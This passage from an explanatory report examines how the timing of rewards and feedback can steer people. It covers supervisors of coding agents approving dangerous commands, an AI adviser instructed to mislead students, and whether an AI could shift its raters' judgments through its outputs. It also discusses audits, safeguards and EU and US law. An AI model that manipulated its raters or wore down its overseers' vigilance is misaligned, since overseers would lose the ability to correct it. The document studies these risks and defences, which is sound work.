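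Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, came close to testing the effect of order alone. They showed 359 people 40 blurred photographs, each with a box where an AI system had supposedly located a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Every participant saw the same photographs, and the system was right on 60% of them overall. For one group its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, for another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed level.

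Early errors made people slightly less willing to accept wrong boxes on difficult photographs. Their own placements overlapped the wrong box by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Half the wrong boxes partly covered the face, so even perfect placement would have overlapped by 12.5%. The groups barely differed on easy photographs, and their trust ratings were almost identical. Each group saw its photographs in a single fixed order, so a few awkwardly placed images could account for some of the five-point difference.

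In a second experiment with 354 people, the system's accuracy differed between groups only in the first session. Participants then heard that developers had updated the system, and in the next session all three groups agreed with it about equally often. People may judge a system afresh when they believe it has changed.

A more extreme order had a larger effect in an older study, *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020). Participants saw a system make 40 insect identifications, 21 of them wrong, with all the errors either first or last. People who had studied insects trusted the system much less when the errors came first. Of the 27 of them who saw that order, 11 said at the end that they didn't trust the system at all, and 5 said their trust had fallen, although the system had only improved. Novices trusted it whatever the order, probably because they couldn't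 recognise the errors. The study measured opinions, though, and nobody had to act on the system's answers.

Whether people can see the failures seems to matter more than their timing. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave 420 students an AI adviser that was either right on all four reasoning questions or wrong on all four. Half the students learned the correct answer after each question. The adviser then recommended a wrong answer to a fifth question, which the student had already answered correctly and with great confidence. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer.

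| Form of advice | Student learned the correct answers? | Adviser had been right | Adviser had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

Students who didn't learn the correct answers showed no reliable sign of distinguishing a good adviser from a bad one. The one-line hints are the closest to feedback-only influence, because they contained no argument. Among students who learned the answers, a run of successes by the adviser, rather than failures, raised the share who followed a bad hint from 6% to 25%. But the two advisers differed in total accuracy, so the increase isn't an effect of order.

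An adviser can win people over without a long run of success. In an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, the reliable adviser persuaded 80% of the students it disagreed with on the first question and 95% by the fourth. With an adviser that was right half the time, the figure fell from 77% to 54%. Trust mostly started high and fell when people saw mistakes. Students with an always-wrong adviser noticed its errors but thought they were about as likely to be accidental as intentional, although the researchers had instructed the adviser to mislead them.

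People may also respond most to feedback at the beginning. In the data that Biswas and colleagues analysed, 240 people learned after each of 30 decisions whether an AI system had been right, then used a slider to estimate how likely it was to be right in future. Two-thirds of the estimates didn't change. About 37% changed on each of the first three trials of a task, compared with roughly 29–33% later. Some people may have changed their minds slightly without moving the slider, so the true rate of learning could be higher.

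Trust ratings of robots fall sharply after a single failure. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust dropped from 76.5 after a success to 57.0 after a failure, and from 74.2 to 54.1 on another task. An apology with a sad face recovered around 40% of each loss, but an apology is a message, so that recovery didn't come from feedback alone. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites earlier work in which the first failure reduced trust the most. The two drops in the 2025 study were nearly equal, which doesn't fit that pattern, although people may have judged the robot afresh when the task changed.

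### Rare faults and frequent false alarms

A reliable system gives its supervisor little practice at finding faults. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes the prevalence effect, in which people say "no" more often and miss more real cases when what they are looking for is rare. The timing of the rare cases may add to this, since moving the rare trials later in Dezfouli and colleagues' go/no-go task slightly increased errors.

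Chance alone can also teach a supervisor that checking is pointless, without anyone arranging the faults. Suppose 3 of 100 requests are faulty and the supervisor checks 10 at random. There is a 73% chance that all ten are fine, in which case the supervisor has spent time checking and found nothing wrong.

An automated aid can make people less careful about the cases it clears. *The message matters* reports an experiment on cancer screening in which participants missed more cancers when a computer aid advised against recalling the patient than when it advised recall.

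Frequent false alarms might instead teach people to disregard warnings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less with warning systems that gave more false alarms, and others in which compliance stayed about the same. Its own participants ignored the warnings whether or not the warnings were fairly reliable. Coding agents can produce hundreds of permission requests for harmless commands in a day, and each request is similar to a false alarm.

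### How often do people approve without checking?

In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the AI company Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when users of its coding agent face too many of these requests and stop paying close attention. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so this rate doesn't mean that users approve them without looking. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they are evidently willing to object when a decision seems worth their attention.

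A better measure comes from 1,053 paid testers who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study was about. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

We would expect that decline from a learner who has approved dozens of requests with no bad result, but tiredness would produce it too. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when each tester saw the dangerous command, so testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and the company published the figures to support replacing most human approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the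 results make it unlikely that the testers reviewed every request carefully.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents, visible failures prompted some participants to look more closely, but the effect didn't always last. This suggests that feedback has some effect on how closely people pay attention, since tiredness alone wouldn't lift after a failure.

The participants in that study ran tests and inspected the agents' results, but these checks couldn't have exposed the hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same whether they were good or bad at finding defects in a task. Checks like these can show a supervisor that the work succeeded even when it is defective. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new review screen helped people find errors faster and made them more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.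 *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors and that people need to follow the work while it is happening.

### Who gets the blame when results come late?

Supervisors of several agents may see a bad result without knowing which agent caused it. Parakh and Feigh studied this with a naval strategy game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026). The 26 participants divided five aircraft between attack and defence over seven minutes. One AI adviser recommended how many to send to attack, and another recommended how many to keep for defence. Participants could watch the battle but learned the final score only at the end, after a series of decisions that affected one another.

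Scores depended mainly on when people launched the defending aircraft, and launching them late and gradually worked best. But after a bad game, people often left their defence unchanged and delayed their attack, which affected scores less. They changed their approach more after bad games than after good ones, particularly if they had been taking risks. Parakh and Feigh conclude that participants blamed the wrong decisions, and therefore the wrong adviser.

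They infer this blame from changes in play, but people may delay an attack out of caution without blaming the attack adviser. The games also varied in difficulty, and an easier game always followed a hard one. Some of the changes after losses may therefore have been sensible adjustments to a weaker opponent. If the finding holds up, it weakens the case for precise steering as well as the case for good supervision. A system can't easily use delayed results to encourage a particular habit if people draw the wrong lesson from them.

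### Can people learn to rate AI outputs differently?

Raters' judgments are used to train AI systems, so a change in how raters judge outputs can later affect a system's behaviour for every user. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change raters' judgments to make them easier for a training algorithm to interpret. Participants compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle, which lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and earned 50 for reaching its destination.

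Suppose one route collects two coins in three moves while heading away from the destination, and another heads straight for the destination for three moves. The coin route has the better score so far, −1 against −3, but leaves the vehicle six moves further from the 50 points. A rater who counts points prefers the coin route, while a rater who judges the quality of the decisions prefers the direct one. The researchers tried three ways of moving people toward one standard or the other.

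| What the researchers changed | Type of influence | Shift toward the intended standard |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed each route's score on the standard | Information | Clear for both standards |
| Taught the standard, then gave practice with feedback | Instruction and feedback together | Clear for both; on a new task, only for counting points |
| Reworded the question | Instruction | Small, and statistically significant only for counting points |

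The rewording was as slight as asking people which path had "better immediate outcomes" instead of which they preferred. The groups who received training or a reworded question had only nine or ten people each, although each person in the training experiment rated 50 pairs of paths.

Only the practice sessions included feedback, and they came with a lesson on what to look for, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the feedback. The researchers also supplied that feedback. An AI system using feedback alone would have to influence its raters through the outputs they rated, without a lesson or a new question. Still, the study establishes that raters' judgments are easy enough to change to make such influence worth testing for.

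### How well does the comparison with two buttons hold?

Unlike people in the button task, supervisors can protect themselves by keeping records, asking colleagues and taking time to inspect. They may also have written rules, and research on rule-governed behaviour suggests that people who follow a rule respond more slowly to changes in reward. This slowness can be a weakness in other settings, but it means that a supervisor who must inspect every command that deletes files will keep doing so after 50 harmless ones.

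A supervisor's options are also rarely equally good. Suppose a check takes one minute and always finds a fault, and a missed fault takes an hour to repair. Checking is worthwhile if more than 1 request in 60 is faulty. Close to that rate, checking and approving without a check take about the same time on average, so the order of good and bad results could easily sway the supervisor's choice. If a missed fault could destroy a company's records, checking is clearly better even when faults are far rarer.

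But supervisors respond to the consequences they experience. They spend the minute on every check, while the lost records may affect someone else or go unnoticed for months. A tired supervisor who reviews many similar requests and seldom hears about missed faults may come to treat approval as the better option even when it isn't. In this respect, supervisors could be easier to influence than people in the button task, who saw immediately whether each press earned a reward.

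Adding more supervisors helps only if they make different mistakes. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* points out that people who see a similar share of rare cases in a similar working environment can develop the same bias, so combining their judgments doesn't cancel the errors. Three supervisors who have each approved hundreds of harmless requests from the same agent may all approve the same dangerous one.

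## Can steering by reward schedule be detected and limited?

An auditor can detect steering in the two-button task only by comparing the list of assigned rewards with the list of the person's presses. Checking the rewards alone would reveal nothing wrong, because each reward is real, the screen reports it correctly, and both buttons are assigned 25 rewards. The controller steers through timing, and tends to put the non-target button's rewards on trials when the person is unlikely to press it.

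### Counting the missed rewards

Suppose a person presses left on 70 of 100 trials and right on the other 30. If the right button's 25 rewards fell at random, the person would find about 30% of them, or 7.5. Suppose the records show that they found only 3. The probability of finding 3 or fewer by chance is

P = Σ C(30, k) × C(70, 25 − k) / C(100, 25), for k = 0 to 3

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k trials out of n. The answer is about 1.8%. That is suspicious, but about one session in 55 would look this bad with nobody steering.

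Real steering can also be much less visible than this. Judging by the published averages for RaCaS, people found about 6.5 of the right button's rewards when left was the target, compared with about 7.5 expected by chance. Luck moves the count by about 2 in a single session, so a typical session under RaCaS would pass the test. Over 36 sessions, the average would vary by only about a third of a reward, so a shortfall of one would stand out.

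An auditor who knows the controller's tactics can do better. RaCaS hides right-hand rewards by assigning them to trials when the left button also has a reward. If both sets of rewards were placed at random, they would overlap on about 6 trials (25 × 25 / 100). The probability of 15 or more overlaps by chance is about 1 in 80,000, so one session could be enough to catch a program that paired that many.

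Other controllers, such as the one Dezfouli and colleagues trained, use different tactics. A more general test would use a learner model to predict each press, then check whether one button's rewards tend to come when it is likely to be pressed and the other's when it is unlikely to be pressed.

All these tests need a record of the rewards that the person never saw, and normally only the operator has one. Outside the laboratory the record may not exist, since nobody knows how many likes a person would have received for a photograph they didn't post. The tests can also give false alarms. If a fishing spot is good for a week, people go there that week and find more fish than chance predicts, although nobody is steering them.

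### Reading the steering from people's choices

In *Attractor Inversion*, a 2026 paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, George and colleagues instead look for signs of steering in the choices themselves, so they don't need the unseen rewards.

They fitted recurrent networks with four internal units to people's choices, with and without a controller. One can then feed such a network the same event repeatedly, such as "pressed this button, got nothing", until its prediction stops changing. The value where it settles is called a fixed point, and it is an attractor if nearby values move toward it. The paper gives fixed points in logits, or log-odds:

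L = ln(P / (1 − P))

In the button task, George and colleagues found a significant change in the fixed points for unrewarded presses but not for rewarded ones (p = 0.396). For unrewarded presses of one button, the fixed point was −0.24 without the controller and +1.11 with it (p < 0.001). If these values are the log-odds of pressing that button again, the probability rises from 44% to 75%.

That pattern makes sense, because a controller that rewards the target only now and then depends on people continuing to press it when they get no reward. But a network fitted to people who pressed the target 70% of the time will predict more target presses whatever led them to press it, so the shift may partly reflect how often they chose the target.

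The go/no-go result is harder to take literally. The fixed point for "do not press" trials moved from −2.81 to +1.32 (p = 0.013). If P is the probability of pressing by mistake, it rises from 6% to 79%. But in Dezfouli and colleagues' version of the task, the controller caused only about two extra errors in 350 trials. A fixed point describes an endless run of identical trials, and only a tenth of the trials in that task were "do not press" trials, so the 79% is mostly the network's extrapolation. The controller also arranged stimuli rather than rewards.

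The data probably come from Dezfouli and colleagues' experiments, because the tasks match, as does the type of network that George and colleagues use for comparison. If so, the steered and unsteered participants were different people, and nobody was observed both before and during steering. George and colleagues' boldest claim is that a person's baseline predicts their susceptibility before any manipulation begins. In that case, the claim would have to rest on simulated steering or on some way of dividing up a session.

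The reported correlation between baseline and susceptibility is −0.60, with a slope of −0.86 logits per logit. A person whose fixed point starts one logit lower is predicted to shift 0.86 logits further. The units suggest that susceptibility is the later fixed point minus the earlier one. In that case, the baseline is part of both quantities being correlated, and a negative correlation is almost guaranteed. If the earlier and later values were unrelated and varied equally, the slope would be −1 and the correlation −0.71. The reported figures are close to these, so the baseline may be a poor predictor of where a person ends up. A better test would correlate the baseline with the target share under steering.

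George and colleagues also classify 36% of people as resistant and describe them as nearly indifferent at baseline, meaning that their fixed points started near zero. The link between indifference and resistance would be useful if it held in people observed before and during steering.

### Would the audit work on a real platform?

The proposed audit fits a small network to each user's log, extracts the fixed point for unrewarded choices, and flags users whose fixed point has drifted outside the natural range. It would need a lot of data per person, since Ji-An and colleagues needed at least 150 trials each even with help from a network trained on many people. A four-unit network may also mistake ordinary memory for steering, because Eckstein and colleagues found that past rewards affect choices in ways that simple learning models miss.

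Estimating the natural range is a bigger problem, because it requires data from people whom nobody is steering, and a platform that personalises everything may have no such users. Drift also has causes other than steering, such as losing interest in a hobby.

If steering were rare, even a fairly accurate audit would mostly flag users who weren't being steered. Suppose a platform steers 10,000 of its million users, and the audit catches all but the 36% who resist, or 6,400 people. If it also flags 5% of everyone else, it raises 49,500 false alarms, and only about one flag in nine is correct.

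Comparing groups would work better than judging individuals. A regulator could require the platform to give a random sample of users rewards whose timing ignores their behaviour. But the regulator could then simply compare that sample's choices with those of other users, without fitting any networks. George and colleagues call their audit deployable, which seems premature for a method shown on two laboratory tasks.

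### Which safeguards would limit the influence?

Showing people the reward the other button would have given stops the controller from hiding rewards. How much this helps depends on how quickly the learner forgets. Exponential weights, which never forgets, still chose the target about 80% of the time under the crude schedule despite seeing every reward. A Q-learner with α = 0.5 and β = 3 that sees both outcomes and updates both estimates is much harder to steer, because it forgets. If the controller rewards left, the target, on every third trial up to trial 73 and saves all the right button's rewards for the last 25 trials, the learner chooses left about 72% of the time for the first 75 trials but only about 8% after that, for a target share of 56%. A better schedule might raise that share slightly. People forget too, so this safeguard looks promising, but no experiment found so far has tested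 it against a controller.

Disclosing the equal totals might also help, but as noted earlier, its effect on people is still untested.

Fixing the schedule in advance prevents the controller from reacting to each person, but the best fixed schedule in the competition still produced about three-quarters of the shift that RaCaS did.

A stronger rule would have an independent party draw the order of the rewards by lottery. Some orders would favour left and others right, but the controller couldn't choose which one to use.

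Forced sampling makes people try the option they have been neglecting. Suppose the software picks 20 trials at random and requires a left press on ten of them and a right press on the other ten. Each of the right button's 25 rewards then has a one-in-ten chance of landing on a forced right press, so the person finds 2.5 of them on average, provided the controller can't predict which trials will be forced and assign the rewards to others. Forced sampling also offers little protection against an attacker who can alter a reward after the choice, as Jun and colleagues' attacks on exploring algorithms showed. In experiments by Vanlooy and colleagues, people who were free to explore showed no lasting preference from a misleading start when the outcomes were gains, which gives forced sampling some indirect support.

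### Can users steer back?

People who know that an algorithm responds to them can try to influence it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides deliberately whether to open an item but stays on it impulsively. The algorithm's objective is to take up as much of the user's time as possible.

Suppose a tempting video holds the user for 20 minutes and a useful one for 5. If the user opens everything, the algorithm gets the most watch time by suggesting the tempting videos. For the useful ones to bring in more, the user has to open fewer than one in four of the tempting ones (5/20) while still opening all the useful ones. Each time the user refuses a tempting video, they give up some enjoyment now for better suggestions later.

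Shirali proves that this benefits only users who look far enough ahead, and that the others end up serving the algorithm's goal. A signal that takes a little extra effort, such as an extra click that means "not interested", greatly reduces how far ahead users must look. This theoretical result concerns an algorithm that chooses content and responds optimally to its users. Shirali cites other researchers' evidence that real users behave strategically, but participants in the button task had less influence over their controllers, whose rules were already set. Refusing to press left could change the next rewards but not the controller's aim.

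### Does the EU's ban on manipulation cover reward schedules?

The European Union's AI Act could cover some reward schedules. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and is likely to cause significant harm as a result.

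A hidden controller in the button task arguably meets much of that description. The rewards aren't subliminal, since people see them, but their purpose is concealed. The ban still wouldn't apply to the experiments, because losing a few cents is not significant harm. Under the Act's recitals, programs that only carry out rules written by people also don't count as AI systems. RaCaS would therefore probably fall outside the definition, while Dezfouli and colleagues' trained network would fall inside it, although both moved people to choose the target about 70% of the time.

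The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the ban. According to Inside Privacy's legal summary, *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the guidelines still allow "lawful persuasion", and a system is likely to qualify if it is transparent, supports free and informed consent and follows other relevant laws. A covert reward schedule would be unlikely to meet the first two conditions.

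Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. One of the Commission's examples is a game that gives children "personalised and unpredictable rewards through addictive reinforcement schedules". The law firm Wiggin stresses that the ban covers only exploitative practices likely to cause serious harm. The law firm Arthur Cox's summary, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, notes an exclusion for toys, games and learning apps that generally benefit their users.

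According to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, the Article 5 bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's guidelines don't cover the further bans that an amending package, the Digital Omnibus, added from 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented. The guidelines are non-binding, and *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

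The Commission has also acted against addictive design under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. TikTok committed to withdraw from the EU a programme that gave users points for tasks such as watching videos, and the Commission made that commitment binding in August 2024. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the same law, citing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. Neither case required the Commission to separate the timing of rewards from their number.

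### American rules on unpredictable rewards

US states have come closer to regulating reward schedules directly, mainly for chatbots. State legislatures considered around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026).

Colorado's law is the most relevant. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* (2026) barred chatbot operators from giving minors points or similar rewards "at unpredictable intervals" with the intent to increase engagement. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026) confirms the bill became law. The official summary of the act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements*, describes a ban on points or rewards to encourage engagement but doesn't mention intervals. The act takes effect on 1 January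 2027.

California considered a similar rule. An early draft of its companion chatbot bill, SB 243 (reproduced by LegiPlex), would have required reasonable steps to prevent rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". Legislators dropped that requirement before the bill became law.

The difference in Colorado's wording could matter a great deal because RaCaS, one of the two strongest reward schedules tested on people, relied on regular intervals. A ban on unpredictable rewards might not cover it, yet might prohibit a harmless random prize. The broader wording in the official summary would cover both regular and unpredictable rewards, at least for minors and where the purpose is engagement.

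*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reads the Colorado act as covering only rewards given at unpredictable intervals and argues that parental controls would be better. Yet its own example of a harmful reward is one a child could predict, since the chatbot unlocks something after a set amount of conversation. ITIF also points to good uses of rewards, such as an educational chatbot celebrating a high test score, which a broad ban might discourage. Parental controls could limit how long a child uses a chatbot or switch its rewards off. They would do less against covert steering, because a parent who sees only the total number of points can't tell which of the child's choices earned them.
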